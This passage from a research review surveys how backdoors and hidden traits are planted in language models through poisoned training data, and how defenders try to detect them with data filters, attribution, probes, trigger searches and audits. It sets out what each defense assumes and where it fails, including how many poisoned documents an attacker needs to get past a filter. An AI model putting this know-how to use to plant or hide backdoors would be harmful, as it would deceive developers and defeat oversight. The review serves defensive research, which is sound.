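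The difference between replacing and deleting answers makes sense if the remaining examples also carry the trait. After a few are deleted, the model can still learn the trait from the rest, while new answers from another teacher train the model against it. Luo and colleagues also found that rewriting answers changed a behavior that deletion had barely affected. But these experiments don't identify which answers caused the trait, because replacing a set of answers can cancel a trait even if that set didn't cause it.

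*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy) makes such experiments possible with openly available models. According to *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026), that paper found that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship can all pass from teacher to student, even after filters remove the examples that obviously show them.

The two readings may also be compatible. In a discussion of the OLMo study, one of the Phantom Transfer researchers suggested that each example could push the model slightly toward a character it already knows, along with that character's other habits and opinions. The features responsible would then be spread across the text in ways nobody can interpret. One of the OLMo researchers was more inclined to think that Phantom Transfer works through very subtle meaning, and that an expert on Catholicism might notice every document leaning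 slightly toward it. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test human reviewers, so this remains open.

The OLMo study has limits that weaken the support for either reading. The team picked the habits by hand and used a small sample of the data. Their fine-tuned model behaved like an assistant in only 49% of tests, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. A reader who tried a quick replication with an AI's help got different results for bold text. The starting model already used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the study, and removing bold from the right examples did reduce its use. The reader warned that the replication could be subtly wrong.

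The second reading is also less relevant to backdoors, because a model can't already associate a newly invented trigger with an attacker's command. So the failure to filter out general habits is weak evidence that the documents behind a backdoor would be equally hard to find.

### Finding the trait in the dataset as a whole

A defender may be able to detect that a dataset carries a trait without being able to identify which examples carry it. Rosser and colleagues tried this on the Phantom Transfer data with GradDiff, a method that looks for the planted trait and doesn't require the target as input.

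According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the work, the test used 4,000 poisoned answers, each paired with a clean answer, and Gemma 3 as both teacher and student. For the four targets, GradDiff produced the labels British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. Each label is close enough to the hidden preference to show an investigator where to look. Labels from a rival method, ActDiff, were less clearly related to the hidden preferences.

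The reason this can work is that random differences between examples tend to cancel when many are averaged, but a consistent lean does not. Suppose each answer gets a score for how British it sounds. Among clean answers, the scores average zero and vary with a standard deviation of σ. Poisoning raises the average by δ. If we average the scores of n independent answers and guess "poisoned" when the result is above δ/2, the chance of a correct guess is

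Φ(√n · δ / 2σ)

where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The table uses δ = 0.05σ, a shift far too small to notice in one answer.

| Answers averaged | Chance of telling a poisoned set from a clean one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 4,000 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% |

A judge that reads one answer at a time, as in the first row, does little better than guessing, however much information it has about the attack. A strict cutoff would mostly remove clean answers that happen to sound British.

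This calculation assumes the defender knows which feature to score. A defender who doesn't must check thousands of features, and some will differ by chance. With 4,000 answers, the planted shift is about 3.2 standard errors above zero, but among 10,000 irrelevant features, about eight would show a shift at least that large. Subtracting clean answers to the same prompts helps, because it removes most of the variation that comes from each prompt's subject. Real defenders seldom have a clean answer to pair with every example, so the paired dataset makes the problem easier than it is in practice.

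Rosser and colleagues also tried to remove the preference once they knew what it was. Replacing poisoned answers with their clean twins generally worked better than deleting them, though some of the benefit came from adding clean data. The next table, with figures from Barlark, shows the effect of replacing 1% of the poisoned answers, or about 40 of the 4,000. SwapMagic is the team's extension of MAGIC, the method that traces an example's effect back through every step of training.

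| How the replaced 1% was chosen | How often the model named the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

A change to 40 examples halved the rate. This can happen even if the preference is spread over thousands of examples, because a small average lean can coexist with large differences between individual examples. Let δ and σ now be the mean and standard deviation of how strongly each example pushes the model toward the preference, again with δ = 0.05σ. If the pushes follow a bell curve, the strongest 1% of examples add up to about 54% of the net push, compared with 1% on average for a random 1%, because most of the other examples nearly cancel each other out.

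Under these assumptions, the strongest examples don't stand out as poisoned, because a clean dataset has almost as many that influence the model just as strongly in the same direction. In the clean dataset, other examples with the opposite effect balance them. Finding the influential examples therefore requires measuring their effect on the model, which would explain why the judge did so much worse than MAGIC.

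This also means that someone could create a preference from clean data by choosing which examples count in training. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, did this with lists of uniformly random numbers, which did not come from a teacher model and carried no hidden trait. They estimated how each number would affect the model's favorite animal, then changed that favorite by leaving selected numbers out of training. No individual document in such a dataset is poisoned, because the bias lies entirely in the selection.

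The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of the same model trained with different random seeds or data orders. Long and Paulo call their results preliminary and don't know why the method works. If Phantom Transfer varies in the same way, the 40 influential examples in one training run may not be influential in the next, and a developer couldn't use them as a general blacklist. The dataset's overall bias should be a more stable sign, because it doesn't depend on a particular run.

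In another test, Rosser and colleagues replaced half of a clean dataset with poisoned answers. Barlark gives a rate of 0% when they chose the half at random and 66% when SwapMagic chose it, slightly more than with the fully poisoned dataset. The 0% result supports the suspicion that mixtures with 40% poison are weak. Since both datasets were half poisoned, the share of poison alone doesn't determine the effect.

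The methods were slow and expensive. Rosser and colleagues also describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favorable test case, because the effect of a data change on training is unusually easy to estimate there. Their first attempts in more realistic settings gave negative results.

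## What filters on training data assume

Rather than trace one known preference, a developer can filter a whole dataset for poison before training the final model. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. Only a few examples are responsible for the behavior.
2. Those examples stand out from clean ones on some score.
3. The developer can compute the score without knowing the trigger.
4. If the developer deletes the examples that stand out and trains again, the behavior disappears.

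The dose experiments support the idea that only a few examples are responsible for simple backdoors. That idea fails for planted preferences like those in Phantom Transfer, which depend on thousands of ordinary-looking answers. Even a small set of poisoned examples may not stand out. For example, the number lists behind Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor look harmless individually.

### Clustering and spectral signatures

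Researchers developed the first filters of this kind for classifiers, which assign each input a label. In a typical attack, someone adds a sticker to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network then gives the same label to a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with the sticker, but it responds to different features in each, so its internal activity should also differ.

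Chen, Carvalho and colleagues turned this idea into a filter in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They train a network on the untrusted data, run every training example through it and record the activity of its last hidden layer. They then group the records by label, compress each one to ten numbers, and divide each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

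K-means returns two clusters even when all the data is clean, so the developer still has to check whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable check was to train a new network without one cluster and have it label the removed examples. If the network mostly gives them a different label, such as "stop sign", the cluster is probably poisoned. Two other checks take less compute. One compares the sizes of the clusters, which are usually similar in clean data, and the other measures how well the clusters separate.

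On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters of the raw pixels. The method also found every poisoned example in a set of movie reviews. But these tests used high shares of poison, partly because Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a backdoor in their traffic-sign network with 10% or less. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean examples separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel.

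Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the same kind of record. For each label, they find the direction v in which the examples vary most, and score each example by

score = ((r − r̄) · v)²

where r is the example's record and r̄ is the average for that label. They delete the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as they expect to be poisoned, and train again from scratch.

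In their tests on small photographs, they added 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean images for one label. The filter usually caught nearly all of them, even with some single-pixel triggers. In one of the hardest cases, the filter missed 57 poisoned images, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% measured on a clean network. Removing most of the poisoned images can therefore be enough to stop an attack, as expected if a backdoor needs a minimum number of examples.

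These attacks relied on mislabeled images with a visible trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against a less conspicuous attack, with 100 poisoned images among 800. The filter found none of them in most tests and about half in one, even though the experimenters specified which label to examine. The high share of poisoned images didn't help because their records overlapped too much with those of clean images.

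### What the spectral guarantee requires

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which their score separates the two groups. Suppose that the clean examples have mean μ₁ and the poisoned ones μ₂, that neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction, and that poison makes up a share ε of the examples with that label. There is then a cutoff along v that misclassifies less than a share ε of either group, provided that

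‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The table shows the distance between the means that this requires.

| Poison share | Distance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 |
| 5% | 11 |
| 1% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 77 |
| 0.00016% | 1,900 |

A share of 1% is realistic for fine-tuning. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on code models succeeded in every test at that share. The last row gives the share of tokens that came from 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus. Web text has no labels to divide it into smaller groups, so the share of the whole corpus is the relevant one unless the developer finds another way to group the documents.

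The poisoned share ε matters because the filter has to estimate the direction v from the data. Poison adds about ε‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² to the variance along the line between the two means. If ε is tiny, some ordinary difference between documents, such as language or subject, will usually account for more variance, and v will point along that difference instead.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller distance doesn't prove that the poison is undetectable. The proof covers very irregular distributions, and poison may be easier to detect in real data. If the scores follow bell curves and the developer already knows the right direction, a cutoff that discards 0.1% of clean documents is 3.1 standard deviations above their mean. Then 96% of the poison exceeds the cutoff when the means are only about 4.8 standard deviations apart, whatever the poison share. The distance in the table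 is much larger because the developer doesn't know the direction in advance.

For a finite dataset of n examples, each described by d numbers, the guarantee also requires n to be at least a constant times d·log(n)/ε. Since εn is the number of poisoned examples, that number must be at least the same constant times d·log(n). With 5,000 numbers per document and 260 million documents, d·log(n) is about 97,000. The proof does not specify the constant, but 250 poisoned documents are probably too few for the guarantee to apply, however far they lie from the clean ones.

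### Tracing a bad output back to the data

Attribution methods score each training example by its estimated contribution to a particular behavior. Most need an instance of that behavior to start from.

The team that had found influence methods no better than chance at identifying harmful examples later proposed a more successful one, RepT, in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). RepT represents each training example by two measurements from inside the model. The first is the internal state at the end of the prompt, and the second is the gradient at the first token of the response, which indicates how that state would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT takes the same measurements for an observed bad output and ranks the training examples by their similarity to it.

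The backdoor test of RepT used 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of them poisoned. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 99.7 to 99.9% of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned. For six methods based on gradients with respect to the model's weights, the figure was 4 to 8%, close to the 5% expected from random selection.

The poison clearly stood out in this test, but computing the score requires a bad output, which nobody has until the trigger has appeared in use. RepT is therefore better suited to investigating an incident than to screening data in advance. Someone who already has a triggered prompt could also search the dataset for its unusual words, although this wouldn't work for a trigger such as a date or a general theme. Li and colleagues measured how well RepT ranks examples, which doesn't establish that deleting them would remove the backdoor.

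Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, assume sparse influence outright. They assign each training example to several random subsets of the data. For each subset, they fit a small adjustment to a finished model's internal state that imitates the effect of training on that subset. To explain a given output, they measure how much each adjustment changes it, which produces a list of effects y. They then choose weights w for the individual examples that minimize

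½‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

where M records which examples are in which subset. There are far more examples than subsets, so many different weights would fit the measurements. The term with λ favors solutions in which nearly all the weights are zero.

If only k of n examples matter, the number of subsets needed grows in proportion to k·log(n/k). In their worked example, 50 of 11.4 million examples are influential, so k·log(n/k) is about 617, and they used 1,000 subsets. For 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, k·log(n/k) would be about 3,500.

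The penalty would produce a short list of examples even if influence were diffuse, so the short list isn't evidence that influence is sparse. The calculation also assumes that the effects of examples add up, which is false when the poisoned documents are redundant. If a corpus had 500 poisoned documents and each subset held a tenth of the corpus, removing any one subset would leave the backdoor working, so the measurements would show no effect to trace to the poison.

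STRIDE's estimates for small pretrained models correlated with the actual effects of training data at only 0.16 to 0.18, still better than every method Dagli and colleagues compared it with. In a separate test, they looked for copies of exam questions that had leaked into fine-tuning data. An existing gradient method found 62% of the copies, and adding STRIDE raised this to 74%.

### Starting from a suspected behavior

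A developer who hasn't seen a backdoor at work can still guess what it might do. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) modifies the influence formula to measure how strongly a training example promotes a concept, such as malice, rather than one particular answer. The concept is represented as a direction in the model's internal state. Influence scores often favor examples that merely share words with the answer under study, and this method reduces that problem.

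Their main datasets mixed equal numbers of benign and misaligned examples, such as bad medical advice. Deleting the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting. In one case, training on a small high-scoring subset produced about ten times as much malice as training on the full dataset. These results are better evidence that deletion changes behavior than a ranking test is, but half of the data was bad.

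The full method still uses outputs in which the fine-tuned model shows the trait. If a backdoor stays hidden, ordinary outputs won't show the trait, so the developer would have to find a way to elicit it. Faster approximations need only the concept direction and the original model, so a developer can apply them before fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues recommend these approximations when the training data and the suspected behavior concern similar subjects, and the slower gradient calculation otherwise.

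In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses, which reduced the success rate of a jailbreak attack by up to 22%. They were trying to prevent the gradual loss of safety that benign-looking data can cause, rather than backdoors. Compute is no longer the main obstacle, because scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight GPUs. At that speed, 260 million examples of similar length would take about 12 days.

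### Scores that require no suspicion

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example without a trigger, a bad output or a guess at the behavior. They compute the gradient of the example's error for the model's output layer and break it into separate directions. A clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so a few directions should account for most of its gradient. A poisoned example also has to teach a link between the trigger and an unusual response, which should spread the gradient over more directions. They measure the spread by

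H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

where p₁ to p₁₆ are the relative strengths of the sixteen largest directions. H is 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all sixteen are equally strong.

The tests of GradSentry used four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, with poison shares from 1% to 90%. It caught every poisoned example at every share. In the main tests, at 10% poison, models trained on the remaining data never showed the backdoor. The filter also withstood an attack that added ordinary text to the poison to make its gradients look normal.

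However, all the attacks aimed to make the model recommend a malicious link, and a behavior closer to the model's normal answers might not spread the gradient as much. The cutoff is also hard to set. Zhao and colleagues place it in the gap between two peaks in the distribution of scores, but 250 documents among 260 million would not form a visible peak. They fall back on a fixed cutoff of 0.7, although the best value varied from about 0.70 to 0.82 across models and datasets. On data with no poison, the filter discarded 0.06% to 10.6% of examples. They have not tested the filter on pretraining data.

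Kowal and colleagues also found poisoned data without knowing the trigger, in a small experiment on a 33-million-parameter sleeper agent. They used crosscoders, tools that break a model's internal state into features and match them across models, to find features that appeared only after the backdoor training. When they ranked the training data by its influence on these features, the poisoned examples were close to the top. The comparison requires a version of the model from before the poisoning. A developer who fine-tunes a trusted model has one, but it may not exist if the poison was in the pretraining data.

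The next table compares what each filter needs with the amount of poison in its tests.

| Filter | What the developer needs | Poison share in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Labels | 10 to 33% of a label |
| Spectral signatures | Labels and an estimate of the poison share | 5 to 10% of a label |
| RepT | A bad output | 5% |
| Concept Influence, main tests | A concept and outputs that show it | 50% |
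| GradSentry | Only the data and a model | 1 to 90% |

Even a poisoning rate of 1% is about 10,000 times the rate for 250 poisoned documents among 260 million. The number of poisoned examples is more realistic. The tests of spectral signatures and RepT both used 250, enough to plant a simple backdoor in pretraining, but mixed them with thousands of clean examples instead of hundreds of millions.

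Clustering and spectral signatures get worse as clean data grows, because they work only if the poison accounts for a noticeable part of the variation in the whole dataset. A score computed for each example separately doesn't have this weakness. As long as the added clean data resembles the old, the fraction of poisoned examples above a given cutoff should stay the same at any corpus size, and so should the fraction of clean examples. RepT placed about one clean example in the top 250 in every two searches, an error rate of roughly 0.01%. At that rate, about 27,000 clean documents in a corpus of 260 million would rank alongside the poison. Web text is much more varied than a set of instructions and answers, so its error rate could be far higher.

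### How much poison a filter must catch

Souly and colleagues' largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. Suppose 250 of them are poisoned and a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. Even if the filter catches all the poison, it also flags 260,000 clean documents, so only about one flagged document in a thousand is poisoned, and no team could read that many to confirm which ones are.

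The developer can delete everything the filter flags. Losing 0.1% of the corpus hardly matters, especially since developers already throw away most of the web pages they collect. Whether the filter works depends on its recall, the fraction of poisoned documents it catches.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant the backdoor at every model size. To leave fewer than 100 out of P poisoned documents, a filter needs

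recall > 1 − 100/P

| Poisoned documents | Recall needed |
|---|---|
| 250 | Over 60% |
| 500 | Over 80% |
| 2,500 | Over 96% |
| 25,000 | Over 99.6% |

A mediocre filter can therefore defeat an attacker who plants the minimum, but the attacker can respond by planting more. If the filter has 90% recall, the attacker needs 2,500 documents in the unfiltered corpus for 250 to survive. In the pipeline that Graf and colleagues studied, this would raise the number of pages the attacker has to try tenfold, from about 190,000 to 1.9 million. That is a real benefit, even though the attack remains possible.

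A filter can do well on common measures of accuracy and still have poor recall at a strict cutoff. For example, Reddy and colleagues tested whether their score could distinguish insecure code from closely matched secure code. In their better result, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that discards 0.1% of the secure examples catches only about 6% of the insecure ones. Discarding 20% of the secure examples raises this to 76%, which would be enough against 250 poisoned documents but not against 2,500.

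Average recall can also mislead because poisoned documents from one attacker tend to share a design, so a filter may catch or miss them together. If a filter catches every document from 96 of 100 attack designs and none from the other four, its average recall is 96%, but an attacker who uses one of those four still gets all 250 documents through.

The figure of 100 comes from a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, and filters would need different recall to stop other behaviors. Pallakonda and colleagues' hidden command never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned fine-tuning examples, so a filter could miss several hundred and still stop it from working reliably. But Muhamed and colleagues' attack used only four well-chosen examples, and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. The documents a filter misses may also be the ones the attacker designed most carefully,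 so 99 of them could be more effective than 99 poisoned documents chosen at random.

### Outvoting the poison

Certified defenses guarantee, without identifying the poison, that up to a stated number of poisoned documents can't change a model's answer, whatever they contain. One such method, deep partition aggregation, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers by vote. A fixed rule assigns each document to a part based only on its content, so adding one document affects only one model.

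Suppose the winning answer gets A votes and the runner-up gets B. In the worst case, each poisoned document takes over a different model and moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. The answer is therefore safe from m poisoned documents if

A − B > 2m

The winner needs a margin of more than 500 votes to withstand 250 poisoned documents. That requires at least 501 models if they all agree, 626 if 90% vote for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, and 2,501 if the split is 60 to 40.

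Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves each with about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on all the data. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every answer. Voting works well for questions with a few possible answers, such as whether an agent should run a command, but less well for free text, where clean models often predict different next words.

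The guarantee requires so many models because it assumes that a single document can take over a model. If a backdoor needs more than 100 documents, far fewer models would be enough. With ten models, 250 poisoned documents spread evenly give each model about 25. An attacker who knows the assignment rule could put all 250 in one part, but would then control only one vote in ten. Controlling six models would take more than 600 documents. Each model would have 26 billion training tokens, enough to train 1.3 billion parameters. The ten-model version is no longer certified, because it depends on the same 100-document figure as the recall calculation.

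Voting requires the number of poisoned documents to be limited, but they don't have to stand out on any score, so it would work against 250 documents that look completely ordinary. The guarantee would require a margin of more than a million votes against the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' strongest agent attack.

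## What inspections of the trained model assume

Someone who downloads a model usually can't search its training data, but can run the model and read its weights. These inspections require the backdoor to be concentrated in some way, such as along one direction in the model's internal state, in a few of its weights, or in a trigger short enough to find by searching. They don't require the number of poisoned documents to be small.

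### Probes for sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a model's internal state shows that it is about to misbehave. The researchers gave a sleeper agent a question, such as whether it was a helpful AI, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the internal state h at the last token, in a middle layer, and subtracted one record from the other to get a direction d. The score of a new prompt is

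score = h(prompt) · d, where d = h("no") − h("yes")

The probe scores a prompt before the model writes an answer, and it can be built without knowing the trigger or the hidden behavior. Anthropic tested it on the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year. Prompts that would set off the backdoor scored higher than harmless ones in 99.3% of comparisons. Similar questions also gave results above 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper agent tested. In Claude 2 without the backdoor, the year made no difference to the score.

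The backdoor was unusually prominent in these models. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and in some layers the internal state for coding questions varied most along a direction that tracked the trigger. Anthropic warned that the way the researchers installed the backdoor might have caused this prominence.

The probe can flag a triggered prompt while a model is in use, but it can't show in advance that the model has no backdoor, because it has nothing to detect until a triggered prompt arrives. False alarms also matter when triggers are rare. Suppose a probe scores a triggered prompt above an ordinary one 99.3% of the time, and the scores for both kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width. At a cutoff that flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts, it would catch about 65% of triggered ones, and a service with a million prompts a day would get about 1,000 false alarms daily.

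### Why a direction can reveal a backdoor without controlling it

If a direction tracks a backdoor, pushing the model's internal state the opposite way might switch the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this technique, called steering, on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026). They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are open models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The model-sharing site Hugging Face has more than 9,000 models with that word in their names, and whoever alters such a model could add a backdoor at the same time.

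Steering along a direction built from six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

A probe can detect a backdoor trigger even when steering along the same direction doesn't stop the hidden behavior. The probe works with any direction that changes when the trigger appears, but steering works only if the behavior depends on that direction. Suppose the trigger raises two features of the model's internal state from 0 to 3, one that represents danger and one that produces the hidden behavior. A probe that reads the danger feature detects the trigger every time. But subtracting 3 from that feature leaves the other at 3, so the model still misbehaves.

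More generally, suppose the behavior depends on w · h for some direction w. Subtracting αd from h, where d is the probe's direction, changes w · h by −α(w · d). If w and d are orthogonal, this change is zero, however well the probe detects the trigger.

In the example, a direction built from the trigger's full effect would include both features, so subtracting it would work. Harabor and colleagues did find that a direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

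Their result means that a high detection score is weak evidence that a probe has found the backdoor's mechanism. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's detection scores, which measured only prediction and came from different models.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger recovery looks for an input that causes an abnormal change in a model's output. The simplest version adds candidate strings to ordinary prompts, one at a time, and measures how often the unwanted behavior appears. This is practical for single tokens, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ strings of five tokens, so a search for longer triggers needs a shortcut.

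Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test searches for backdoor triggers. The inspector knows which behavior to look for but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. In one test, the team tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on roughly 150 prompts. The real trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 settings and was among the top three in 17. This test was somewhat easier than a real search, because the team included the trigger among the candidates and placed it where it had appeared in training.

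Some searches for the trigger failed because many other strings worked too. One model was trained to label harmful prompts as safe when the trigger appeared, but 97% of the random tokens had the same effect. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious even if the inspector never finds the trigger.

Searches that use the model's gradients to improve a string step by step found general jailbreaks, which make a model misbehave without a backdoor, but never found the planted trigger. When the search was rewarded for moving the model away from its known refusal direction, it produced stronger jailbreaks but still recovered no triggers.

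A measure of curvature did better. Let B measure how strongly the model is refusing, and let σ measure how much a small change in the input can alter B's dependence on the weights. The score for a candidate string is

ρ = σ(prompt with the string) / σ(prompt alone)

Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to bypass the weights that carry out refusal, which would make ρ small, and an ordinary jailbreak only to weaken the refusal. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in a companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, that combining ρ with the refusal measure recovered 42% of triggers, compared with 0% for two gradient searches.

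### Microsoft's search through memorized text

A team at Microsoft narrowed the search by making models reproduce their own poisoned training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, had noticed that sleeper agents reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings.
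2. Find strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Score short pieces of these strings by their effect on the model.
4. Check whether any of the ten best pieces greatly changes the model's answers to ordinary prompts.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger: the other tokens in the prompt attend little to the trigger's tokens, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The method therefore works best when the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt and then produces a narrow range of outputs.

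The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either did not appear in the recurring strings or was not among the ten best candidates.

The backdoor often activated without an exact match to the trigger. In the smallest models, single tokens from the trigger activated it about half the time. An attacker could remove this advantage for defenders by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

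The last step of the method depends on some knowledge of the hidden behavior, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method assumes none. For the fixed sentence, they measured how similar the model's answers became, and for insecure code, they used a program that finds security holes. Other behaviors would need other measures.

The tests also used a very high proportion of poisoned data. For the fixed sentence, half of the about 2,600 training examples were poisoned. These examples were in the chat format that the first step uses as its prompt, whereas poisoned web pages usually wouldn't be.

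### Triggers that are hard to search for

Triggers made of ordinary text or circumstances are harder to recover than short fixed strings. A date or a subject can appear in many wordings, so there may be no recurring string to extract. Models are also supposed to respond differently in different circumstances. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a model that answers in Spanish when asked to. The request works much like a trigger, so they argue that an inspector has to know which behaviors are unwanted.

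A trigger based on a broad theme can be easier to approximate. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to drop its refusals when a prompt mentioned a certain US politician, but the names of two other politicians also worked up to 97% of the time. A search could therefore identify the general subject without finding the exact trigger.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind when the hidden action is known. They searched for a change to the model's internal state that makes it take the action, then compared that change with interpretable features to guess the trigger. One of their methods extends the method in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, which had detected backdoors in a 1.8-billion-parameter model on simple arithmetic. Their methods recovered triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. One possible reason is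 that a change can produce the action without resembling the trigger's effect inside the model.

Triggers with several parts are also harder to recover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained backdoors that required up to ten strings to appear together. An existing search method proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's reactions showed which ones worked. With one or two strings, a second model learned the rule from these reactions as easily as from correct labels. Some runs failed with nine strings and most failed with ten, even with 10,000 examples.

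### Looking for what training changed

An inspector who has the original model can compare it with the fine-tuned version. *Watch the Weights* (2025) assumes that new behavior is concentrated in the strongest directions of the weight change. Monitoring these directions stopped up to 100% of backdoor attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of normal inputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject changes its activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data.

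Like the comparison with crosscoders, these methods need a version of the model from before the poisoning. A large, varied fine-tuning dataset could also hide a small amount of poison, because the strongest changes would then come from the clean data.

*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) reduces the need for an exact original model. Its method trains a reference model to match the suspect model on harmless text, then looks for inputs on which the two still differ. In a test on two Llama-2 models with a jailbreak trigger, the reference shared the suspects' base model but was not their direct ancestor. The method couldn't recover the trigger, but the largest differences were on requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and explosives, which showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

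Hughes and colleagues tested more directly whether backdoors are localized by deleting parts of their models. Removing half the attention heads cut the average success rate of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another kind of layer cut it to 7%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from about 58% to between 43% and 45%. They consider this evidence that refusal backdoors are more localized than general knowledge.

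But guessing gives 25% on MMLU. Above that level, the models lost about 40 to 45% of their score, while the backdoor lost 52% and 67% of its success rate, a modest difference. For backdoors that made answers negative, the success rate fell from 46% to 26%, about the same proportion as the models' score above guessing. With 90% of the model removed, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, though a badly damaged model may write text that sounds negative for other reasons.

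### Auditing without the trigger

Behavioral audits examine what a model writes. Draganov and colleagues ran three kinds on the models they had given hidden preferences. In the first, they asked direct questions, such as what the model's favorite thing was. In the second, called prefilling, they wrote the beginning of an answer, such as an unfinished sentence about the model's loyalty, and the model completed it. In the third, they used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the audited model over several steps and another judges the conversation.

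The audits sometimes identified the attack but did worse when the preference had a trigger, because an auditor can find little evidence of a well-hidden backdoor unless a question resembles the trigger.

Auditors can also look for a backdoor's side effects. In ToxScreen, backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 percentage points, while average scores across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of those for clean models. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered TruthfulQA scores, and those that made answers negative raised them. But ToxScreen compared each model with a clean copy fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. A real auditor wouldn't have that copy, and clean fine-tuning might also change the score.

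An auditor could also hit the trigger by chance. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and it always works, the auditor needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. An invented string might never come up. Ordinary triggers, such as Hu and colleagues' file paths, are easier to hit. If such a trigger appears in one task in a thousand and works half the time, about 6,000 realistic tasks give the same 95% chance. An attacker who chooses a common trigger so that the backdoor activates by itself also makes it easier to find, provided that the auditor tests the right kind of work and notices the harmful action.

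### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few small details.

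One construction uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker adds a hidden mechanism that changes the classifier's answer when the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only query the classifier can't feasibly find even one input on which its answer differs from the original's. The proof of this assumes that signatures can't be forged, and it applies to any classifier. These backdoors can also survive further training.

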